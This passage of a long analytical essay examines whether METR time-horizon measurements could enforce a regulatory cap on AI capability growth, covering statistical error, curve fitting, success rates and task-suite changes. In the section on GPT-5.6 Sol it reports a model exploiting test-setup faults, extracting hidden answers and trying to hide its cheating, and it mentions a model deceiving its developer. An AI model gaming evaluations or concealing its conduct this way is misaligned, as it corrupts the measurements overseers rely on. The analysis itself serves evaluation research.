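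Pairing also can't remove luck that favors one model. About 15% of TH1.1, or 34 tasks, is public. Barry refitted every model's curve without those tasks, and most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5 was among the models that hardly changed, the ratio on the private tasks is between 1.3 and 1.6, and Opus 4.6 stays well within a doubling cap.

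Barry traced nearly all of the difference to a few machine learning tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. In one, the model must write a program that gets an older language model, GPT-3.5, to solve coding-contest problems in the language Rust. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in all of them. On another task, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does seem to be particularly good at optimization problems like these. Its horizon therefore depends heavily on how many such problems METR happened to include, though that doesn't necessarily make it wrong. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar point about the older suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes raised a model's horizon significantly.

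### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exact. If all of those times are too long by the same factor, the error does no harm to a horizon cap. For example, doubling every recorded time would double both horizons and leave their ratio at 2.45. Several of METR's choices change all the times by roughly the same factor. Top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the people METR hired, and using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the task times by about 25%.

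ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis estimates the size of these errors. A systematic error as large as the spread in how fast people work would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is nearly as large as the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but it would move both models' horizons together. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

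METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. Counting them raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. Because the increase differs between models, it doesn't fully cancel when one model's horizon is divided by another's. If one model gets the smallest increase and the other the largest, the ratio changes by about 15%. Opus 4.6 would still be over the cap, with a ratio of at least 2.1. But o3 exceeded the cap by only one minute, so counting failed attempts could bring it under.

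Errors that grow with task length distort the ratio more. Suppose a task recorded as twice as long as another really takes only 1.7 times as long. A measured ratio of 2.45 then corresponds to a true ratio just under 2, and Opus 4.6 should have passed.

The recorded lengths of the long tasks are especially open to doubt. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the other 26. Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that have both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For a single person's measured time, the factor was about three. The tasks at the top of such a list are probably there partly because someone overestimated them. Short tasks are more common than long ones, so a task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to really take 12 than a task recorded at 12 hours is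 to really take 20.

Barry tried two ways to see how much this matters. The simpler one counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15% and older models' by less. The other, called SIMEX, adds increasing amounts of noise to the human times, tracks how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That would bring the ratio below 2 unless the same adjustment lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by more than 22%. Barry warns against relying on this result, and the warning seems justified, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

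The bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test, stronger people on harder tasks, would push the other way and make the true ratio higher than 2.45.

This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time hardly changes, because the trend covers a much longer distance than any single step. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is more than 14 doublings. A 30% error in Opus 4.6's horizon is about half a doubling, which is under 4% of the whole rise but 40% of the step from Opus 4.5. A regulator could therefore be fairly confident about the pace of progress over several years and still have little idea whether the latest model had broken the rule.

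### The choice of curve

A stranger problem is that doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. Barry took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model does at least as well as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Even strong models occasionally fail one. Such a failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the program fits a flatter one, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop steeply where the model begins to struggle. Only Opus 4.6 was substantially affected, so its ratio to Opus 4.5 would have been about 1.8 without them. Anthropic could therefore have made the model comply with a doubling cap by eliminating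 its failures on very short tasks.

Barry also fitted Opus 4.6's results with about ten other methods, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. The highest 50% horizon was about one and a half times the lowest, and most of the alternative estimates were below METR's. To see which methods predict best, Barry removed one task family at a time, refitted the curve and compared its predictions with the results on the missing family. A version that gives all models the same slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian used a larger set of scores and also found that this version beat METR's method on all but one.

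With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes. The ratio would then be under 2 as long as Opus 4.5's horizon, recalculated the same way, stayed above 4 hours 10 minutes. So Opus 4.6 might well have been allowed under the method with the best predictions, though it would have been blocked under METR's official method. Barry points out that these alternatives all fall within the published interval, but that offers little reassurance because the interval is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

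### Who bears the error

A regulator enforcing a horizon cap would have to decide whether a model complies despite this uncertainty. It could stop a model when the estimated ratio is above 2, only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above 2, or whenever the upper end is above 2. For models with intervals as wide as those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the choice of rule matters more than the limit itself.

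| The rule stops a model if | Highest estimate that passes, unrelated errors | Highest estimate that passes, correlation of 0.8 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the estimate is above 2 | 2 | 2 | Stopped |
| the lower end is above 2 | 6.4 | 3.4 | Allowed |
| the upper end is above 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Stopped |

*Three ways to enforce a doubling cap, assuming the proportions of the intervals above.*

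If the rule uses the estimate, a model whose true ratio is exactly 2 has roughly an even chance of passing. Some developers would have to hold back models that were within the limit, and the public would be exposed to some models that were over it. The errors wouldn't predictably favor either side, but a developer could submit slightly different versions of a model until one measured low enough, so the rule would have to count those as attempts at the same step.

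Using the lower end means the regulator has to prove a violation. The public then bears most of the risk from measurement error, since a developer could release a model with an estimated ratio of 3, and in the worst case 6, before the regulator had enough proof. Developers would also gain from poor measurement, so a company that expected its next model to be a large improvement would have no reason to help METR build longer tasks.

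The excess also accumulates if each permitted model becomes the next reference, because developers can then use the full margin for error at every step. If the measurement errors are unrelated, three steps could multiply the measured horizon by about 260, although a doubling cap is supposed to allow only a factor of eight. The regulator could limit this by comparing every model with one fixed starting model and raising the permitted ratio from 2 to 4 to 8. The margin would then apply only once, and three steps could multiply the horizon by at most about 26.

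If the rule uses the upper end of the interval, developers have to prove that they are within the limit, and measurement error counts against them. This gives them a reason to pay for more long tasks and to time more people on them. But when models are near the limit of a suite's longest tasks, the rule amounts to a ban. In the table, a new model would have to score clearly worse than the reference model before the upper end of its ratio fell below 2.

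Even an ordinary improvement could fail such a test. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate is 1.2 times GPT-5's horizon on the same suite, but the upper end of the interval is 2.6 times it. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement after considering the horizon along with hand-scored tasks, other benchmarks and its own impressions of the model.

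Claude Opus 4.5 would have done even worse. METR's first estimate of its horizon was 1.8 times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, and the upper end of the estimate's range was more than seven times as long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought the upper figure, over 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. Stopping a model because of that figure would be hard to defend.

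A regulator who wants more protection would probably do better to keep the estimate as the test and lower the cap, say from 2 to 1.5. This also shifts the error towards developers, but the regulator chooses the size of the shift, whereas under the upper-end rule it depends on how far a curve happens to run past the last task in the suite.

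## o3 to GPT-5: the same step at two success rates

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 25 minutes. The figures for OpenAI's o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and about 20 minutes, as the forum user tdko reported in *tdko's shortform*. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 1.5 times o3's at a success rate of 50%, but only 1.25 times at 80%. A cap of 1.4 would have stopped GPT-5 if the rule named 50% and allowed it if the rule named 80%. (These figures come from TH1. On TH1.1 both 50% horizons are longer, and their ratio is 1.8.)

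The measurements are too rough to show that the true ratios differ. A reply to tdko gives GPT-5's 95% intervals as 1 to 4.5 hours at a 50% success rate and 8 to 65 minutes at 80%. But if a regulator goes by METR's best estimates, the choice of success rate determines whether the step from o3 to GPT-5 is within the limit.

The choice of OpenAI's own model as the reference matters here. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, while o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shared the 80% record of 20 minutes. GPT-5 beat both records by a factor of about 1.25, so a cap of 1.4 times the record would have allowed it at either success rate.

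### Why the ratio changes with the rate

Solving METR's logistic formula for the task length gives the horizon at any success rate q:

log₂(H_q) = (α − logit q) / β

Here logit q is the natural logarithm of q/(1 − q). It is zero at 50%, 1.386 at 80% and 4.595 at 99%. Subtracting the old model's equation from the new model's, whose values carry a prime, gives the horizon ratio:

log₂(H′_q / H_q) = α′/β′ − α/β − logit q · (1/β′ − 1/β)

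If both models have the same slope β, the last term is zero and the ratio is 2^((α′ − α)/β) at every success rate. If the new model's curve is flatter, 1/β′ is larger than 1/β, and the ratio shrinks as the required success rate rises.

A model's two published horizons are enough to recover its slope, because β = 1.386 / log₂(H₅₀/H₈₀). The 50% horizon is 4.6 times the 80% horizon for o3 and 5.5 times for GPT-5, which gives slopes of about 0.63 and 0.56. That small difference accounts for the whole disagreement between the two ratios. Extending the curves to other success rates makes it more obvious:

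| Success rate | o3 | GPT-5 | Horizon ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 7 hours | 12.5 hours | 1.8 |
| 50% | 92 minutes | 137 minutes | 1.5 |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.25 |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 1.1 |
| 99% | 35 seconds | 29 seconds | 0.8 |

*METR published the 50% and 80% horizons. The other rows follow from the logistic curves through them.*

The ratio falls below 1.4 at a success rate of about 62%. Above about 96%, GPT-5 appears weaker than o3, which is hard to believe and probably reflects the fitted curves more than the models.

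The results at the two success rates differed far more for Claude Opus 4.5. Its first published 50% horizon was 1.8 times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but both models' 80% horizons were between 27 and 32 minutes, as *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* points out. Under a cap of 1.4 times on growth in the 80% horizon, Opus 4.5 would not have counted as a step.

Whether Claude Opus 4.6 would pass a doubling cap also depends on the success rate. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, and METR's figure for Opus 4.5 on the same suite seems to have been 42 minutes before the statistical correction of March 2026. The ratio is therefore about 1.7, or a little less, since the correction generally raised 80% horizons. Opus 4.6 would then pass at 80% but fail at 50%, where the ratio is about 2.45.

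### Whether the slopes really differ

METR fits a separate slope for each model, but a shared slope predicted unseen results better in the tests of alternative curves. Barry had planned only to pull each model's slope part of the way towards the average, but the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal. Nguyen and Fithian found that separate slopes did better on only one of 12 scores, which was for the 50% horizon. The shared slope did better on all three scores for the 80% horizon.

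METR already assumes a common slope for the many benchmarks that publish only an overall percentage, because that percentage isn't enough to work out both a horizon and a slope. For those benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) sets β to about 0.6, the average on the original suite. With that slope, every model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The better predictions show that METR has too few tasks to estimate each model's slope well, so estimating the slopes separately adds more noise than information. The slopes may still differ, but this makes little difference to a horizon cap. If the regulator can't tell whether GPT-5's curve is really flatter than o3's, it has no good reason to treat the ratios of 1.5 and 1.25 as separate findings about the model. A refit with a shared slope would give a single ratio, presumably between the two.

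The separate slopes can also shorten a model's 80% horizon when it gets better at very long tasks, because the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve can't vary independently. In its note on limitations, METR calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

Failures on easy tasks also have a large effect on the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes lengthen its 50% horizon, but without them its 80% horizon would almost double, to over two hours. Barry's alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

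### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t / H₅₀)

The 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's explanation is that a long task has many steps, any of which can make the attempt fail, and that agents aren't good at recovering from mistakes.

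Setting S(t) equal to q gives the horizon at any other success rate:

H_q = H₅₀ · ln q / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The curve has no slope parameter to estimate, so the horizon ratio between two models is the same at every success rate, and a cap wouldn't need to specify a success rate.

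The measured gap is wider than Ord's model predicts. The 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise, but 0.22 times for o3, 0.18 for GPT-5 and about 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5 alone, the difference could be chance, since Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and METR's interval runs from 8 to 65. Chance is less likely to explain why all four ratios are below the prediction.

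In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that adds a second parameter, k, for how the risk of failure changes during a task. At k = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For humans k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as a model would do better than the model on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

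Ord pointed out in the earlier paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling risk even if the risk is constant within each task, because the attempts that survive for long are mostly at the easy tasks. A falling risk therefore doesn't have to mean that agents become more reliable as they work.

For a cap, it matters more that k has hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lower the risk at every point in the task. If two models have the same k, the ratio of their horizons is again the same at every success rate. Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because its long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon suggested a lower k, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. Ord suspects noise, which fits the finding that a shared slope predicts better.

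### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

Even an 80% success rate is low for a model that works without supervision, so a regulator might prefer to cap the 99% horizon. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths. This estimate makes sense because a model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 unrelated tasks without a failure. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total, spread over lengths from about a second to 30 hours.

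The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, so METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero and the horizon ratio would be undefined. Most tasks would have to be very short as well, and METR considers such tasks harder to design and to time people on.

Extending a curve from the existing data doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon. The logistic curve fits METR's results about as well as Ord's newer one, and slightly better if anything, but according to Ord the newer curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at nearly the same pace. That may well be true over several years, but it doesn't predict the change from one model to the next, as the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 show.

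### Moss's critique of the 80% horizons

The 80% figures may be badly wrong too. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that they overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. Moss reanalyzed METR's results with item response theory, a method that testing agencies use to score exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

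An 80% horizon can then mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, 98% on an easy one and 30% on a hard one. Its average over the three is 69%, because an easy task can add at most 20 points while a hard one can take away up to 80. The model would need shorter tasks to average 80%, so its marginal horizon is less than an hour. At 50%, an easy task can add as much as a hard one can take away, and the two definitions agree.

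Moss thinks the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, and it is far shorter than the typical horizon because tasks in METR's suite vary so much in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. The best models in the analysis had a marginal horizon of around 6 minutes, which Moss admits sounds rather short to anyone who has used them.

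Researchers connected with METR agreed in the comments that the marginal horizon is the right one, but said that METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy and hard together, so variation in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss acknowledged that it was wrong to call METR's figures typical horizons, but did not concede that they are marginal ones.

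A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician guesses that Moss's horizons came out so short because Moss included tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. If METR estimates that a four-hour task takes one hour, the task looks unusually hard for its length, and Moss's model treats the bad estimate as real variation in difficulty. This seems plausible, and together with the concession it makes the tenfold error doubtful. But two careful analyses of nearly the same data give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of ten or more.

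This dispute affects a horizon cap less than it affects the horizons themselves, provided the error is about the same for every model. Moss describes the difference as a shift in level that moves forecasts by about a year at most. For the model that seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes. Both are five to six times the corresponding figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two models' 50% horizons on TH1.1 differ by a similar factor. METR's 80% horizons, 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give a ratio of only 2.8, although they come from different suites.

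### Which rate a cap should use

Some dangerous acts only have to work once. A criminal who uses a model to break into company networks can try a hundred companies and ignore the failures. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success 89% of the time. Repeating the same task helps much less. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so retrying could raise its success rate there from about half to two thirds at most. But the criminal can choose new targets, and the model will be able to break into some of them.

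A low success rate such as 20% would be the natural choice for acts like these. But GPT-5's 20% horizon comes out at 12.5 hours, a length at which METR has few tasks, and a stronger model's would be longer than any task in the suite.

High success rates matter when nobody checks the work. If a model has to complete ten tasks in a row, each building on the last, it completes all ten 11% of the time with an 80% success rate per task and 90% of the time with a 99% rate. A model trying to deceive its developer also needs a high success rate if a single failure would give it away. A cap on the length of tasks a model can complete at a 50% success rate could miss a model that became much more reliable on short tasks without improving much on long ones.

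There is also an argument against using any fixed rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that trends at fixed reliability probably understate how fast models are approaching human performance, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. According to METR, some of them failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so these rates are probably too low. Still, a model with an 80% horizon of 12 hours would have to succeed far more often on tasks of that length than METR's testers did.

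The best choice is probably the 50% horizon with one slope for all models. Success rates near 50% are the easiest to measure, and with a shared slope the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at 20% or 80% as at 50%. This choice would also remove developers' incentive to leave careless errors on easy tasks uncorrected, which could keep a strong model under a cap on METR's current 80% horizon.

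However, a shared slope hides any real change in reliability. A regulator could check for such a change by comparing a new model's failures on short tasks with the number the shared curve predicts. A model that failed far less often than predicted would need a closer look, even if its horizon ratio were well under the cap.

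## When the task suite changes: January and November 2026

METR changed its task suite twice in 2026, and the first change alone would have determined whether Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded a cap set at twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite, TH1, but 1.5 times on its replacement, TH1.1. METR has to keep changing the suite because models outgrow the tasks, so a cap lasting more than a year or so would need a way to carry its limit over from one suite to the next.

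### What METR changed in January

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, 34% more than TH1. METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 others by rewriting the task, re-estimating the human time or both. The remaining 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, are unchanged. The tasks that METR removed or altered generally had confusing descriptions, scoring mistakes or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work.

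Nearly all the additional long tasks have estimated human completion times. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and on five of the 31 in TH1.1.

When METR re-measured 14 models on the new suite, recent models came out stronger and both versions of GPT-4 came out much weaker.

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
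| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which is natural when tasks are added without a rigid selection rule. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals allow for replacing every task, and a large share of the tasks stayed the same.

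Because the changes were so uneven, some of the ratios between models moved a long way.

| Step | Ratio on TH1 | Ratio on TH1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 to November 2023 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 1.7 | 2.02 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

A doubling cap would have allowed o3 and stopped Opus 4.5 on TH1, but stopped o3 and allowed Opus 4.5 on TH1.1. The improvement between the two versions of GPT-4 on TH1 disappears on TH1.1. Measured from Opus 4, Opus 4.5 breaks the cap on both suites, so the choice of suite mainly affects steps near the limit. Many steps would be near the limit under a real cap, because developers would aim to land just below it.

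A regulator who mixed the suites could get two further ratios between Opus 4.5's horizon and GPT-5's. Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite is 2.3 times GPT-5's on the old one, and its horizon on the old suite is 1.35 times GPT-5's on the new one.

### New test software

METR moved its tests from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time. When it compared the two programs on the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6 minutes under Inspect. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompt.

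Two other models in the comparison would have caused a regulator more trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while Opus 4.5's was 289 under Vivaria and 270 under Inspect. On the same tasks, Opus 4.5 therefore had 2.4 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon under Vivaria but 1.6 times under Inspect. METR reported significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3, so this change is probably due to chance, and rerunning the test is apparently enough to move a ratio across a doubling cap.

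METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new suite under both programs, and no model's time horizon differed by more than three minutes between the two. METR attributes most of the change between TH1 and TH1.1 to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software.

A cap would still need a rule for which scaffold each model gets. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, then picks either a general scaffold such as ReAct or a product such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Using the same scaffold for all the models being compared would isolate improvement in the models themselves. Giving each model its best scaffold would come closer to what users get and would also count improvements in the scaffold, which can make a system more dangerous too.

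Using a completely different set of tasks changes horizons much more. Horizons calculated from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, were several times longer than METR's. This difference would cancel out of a ratio only if it were a constant factor, which the uneven changes between TH1 and TH1.1 give reason to doubt.

### Running out of long tasks

A model reached the upper end of TH1.1's range within a few months of the suite's release. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, The Decoder reported. METR described this as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

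Because Mythos Preview's horizon is given only as "at least" 16 hours, the estimate is nearly useless for a doubling cap. Sixteen hours is 1.3 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon and well within the 24-hour limit. But if the true figure was 30 hours, Mythos Preview was over the limit, and TH1.1 couldn't have shown it. The interval runs from 0.7 to 4.6 times Opus 4.6's horizon.

Making Mythos Preview the next reference model would have been even harder, because the limit for its successor would have been at least 32 hours and the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

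Like Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 had no measured horizon in May. METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release, so it tells readers not to treat its results page as a complete record of the most capable models. Skipping releases is reasonable for a research group, but a regulator could hardly do it.

More than six months passed between the warning on May 8 and the release of the new suite on November 20. During that time, a regulator could still have approved models whose horizons were clearly below 16 hours. It could also have approved a model that solved no more of the long tasks than the reference model did, because that comparison requires no estimate of the horizon. It would have had to guess the horizon of any stronger model. If the best horizon doubled every 3.6 months, approving every model could have allowed nearly two doublings, or growth of about three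 and a half times. Companies would have been delayed for half a year if the regulator had instead refused every model because METR lacked test tasks.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test setup, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

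METR normally counts an attempt with cheating as a failure. This gives the model a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the same attempts as successes gives a horizon of over 270 hours. METR considers neither figure reliable. The model's horizon is 0.9 times that of Opus 4.6 by the first method and more than 22 times by the second.

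Neither method is obviously right. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, passing honestly three times, failing honestly once and cheating twice. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 83% if it counts as success. Excluding the two cheating attempts gives 75%, but this can also bias the result, because a model may cheat mostly when it can't find an honest solution.

METR's usual method avoids exaggerating what a model can do. Under a cap, the same method would favor the developer, because cheating would shorten a model's measured horizon and make it easier for the model to pass. A test with a high rate of cheating should probably be treated as invalid. METR would then close the loopholes and retest the model while the developer waited. This would give the developer a reason to train its models not to cheat, although a model that learned to hide its cheating better would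 be a worse problem.

A measurer whose result decides whether a product may be sold would also need the right to publish that result without the company's permission. In this case, METR had received sensitive information from OpenAI, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of METR's post about the evaluation.

### The suite of November 2026

Newsroom America reports that METR's new suite, TH2, has tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

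If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 3.3 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but the 12 hours were measured on TH1.1, not TH2. Horizons for the five recent models that METR lists on both earlier suites rose by 7% to 55% between TH1 and TH1.1. If TH2 lengthened horizons by similar amounts, the ratio on a single suite would be between 2.1 and 3.1, still above a doubling cap. The ratio would fall below 2 if TH2 lengthened horizons by more than two thirds, which is possible because TH2 seems to differ from TH1.1 more than TH1.1 did from TH1.

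Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. As on TH1.1, the estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high more often than too low. These errors affect a new model's result more than an older reference model's, because the older model's curve falls to 50% among shorter tasks, where METR has timed more people. If many long tasks are overestimated, the latest step would therefore tend to look larger than it was.

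Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their report on the update that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and include an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizons. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A regulator would want such plots before using a new suite, because an odd group of tasks can affect a ratio without showing up in the horizon itself.

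Models did much worse on METR's tests of judgment than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models were asked to design an evaluation that METR could use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the model that reached "borderline above the bar". There are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

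A rating such as "borderline above the bar" isn't a length of time, so it can't be part of a horizon ratio. A model could get much better at choosing research directions while its coding hardly changed, and a horizon cap wouldn't restrict it. This limitation would matter most to people who want a cap to slow the automation of AI research, which depends on that kind of judgment.

### What longer tasks cost

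If METR timed two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the work would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 paper combined. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $320,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

The real cost would be higher because people often fail at long tasks. METR's testers succeeded a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If that rate held at 32 hours, getting two successes on each of the 50 tasks would take about 500 attempts and up to 16,000 hours. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than paying them, since each attempt would take a skilled professional most of a working week.

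TH1.1 became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same is true of later suites, a regulator enforcing a doubling cap with a 40-hour reference model, who has to be able to measure a horizon of 80 hours, needs tasks of up to about 160 hours. The longest would take a person a month of full-time work. Each further doubling that the cap permits also doubles the time people need for the longest tasks, so the cost of enforcement grows in proportion to the horizon.

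METR could replace some of the timing with AI models that judge how hard a task is, after calibrating them on tasks with known human times. It could also gather data from people's ordinary work. These methods are cheaper, but some of them wouldn't give results in human hours. METR might then be able to tell which of two models was stronger but not whether its horizon was twice as long, and a horizon cap couldn't be applied. Lee warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

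Testing also takes time. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but the process takes one to two weeks because METR has to restart runs, repair tasks, check for cheating and make sure the model had a large enough budget of text to work with.

### Whether the tasks are realistic

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart. Researchers and businesspeople post it constantly, often suggesting that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the tasks behind the chart are unlike most real work.

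METR agrees with much of this. It says its tasks are much cleaner than paid work, and it found that models do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it. METR makes the tasks self-contained so that the test is fair to both people and models.

The strongest recent criticism uses data from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. The real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports this criticism. It reports a test of six models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, in which none met the standard the organization sets for employees.

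Naam's gap may be smaller than it looks. The extrapolations convert scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR horizons, so they aren't METR's own measurements. If OpenAI and Google counted the time their own staff would need, part of the gap also comes from who does the work. If the 5- to 18-fold difference between outside contractors and the maintainers of METR's own code applied here, it would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

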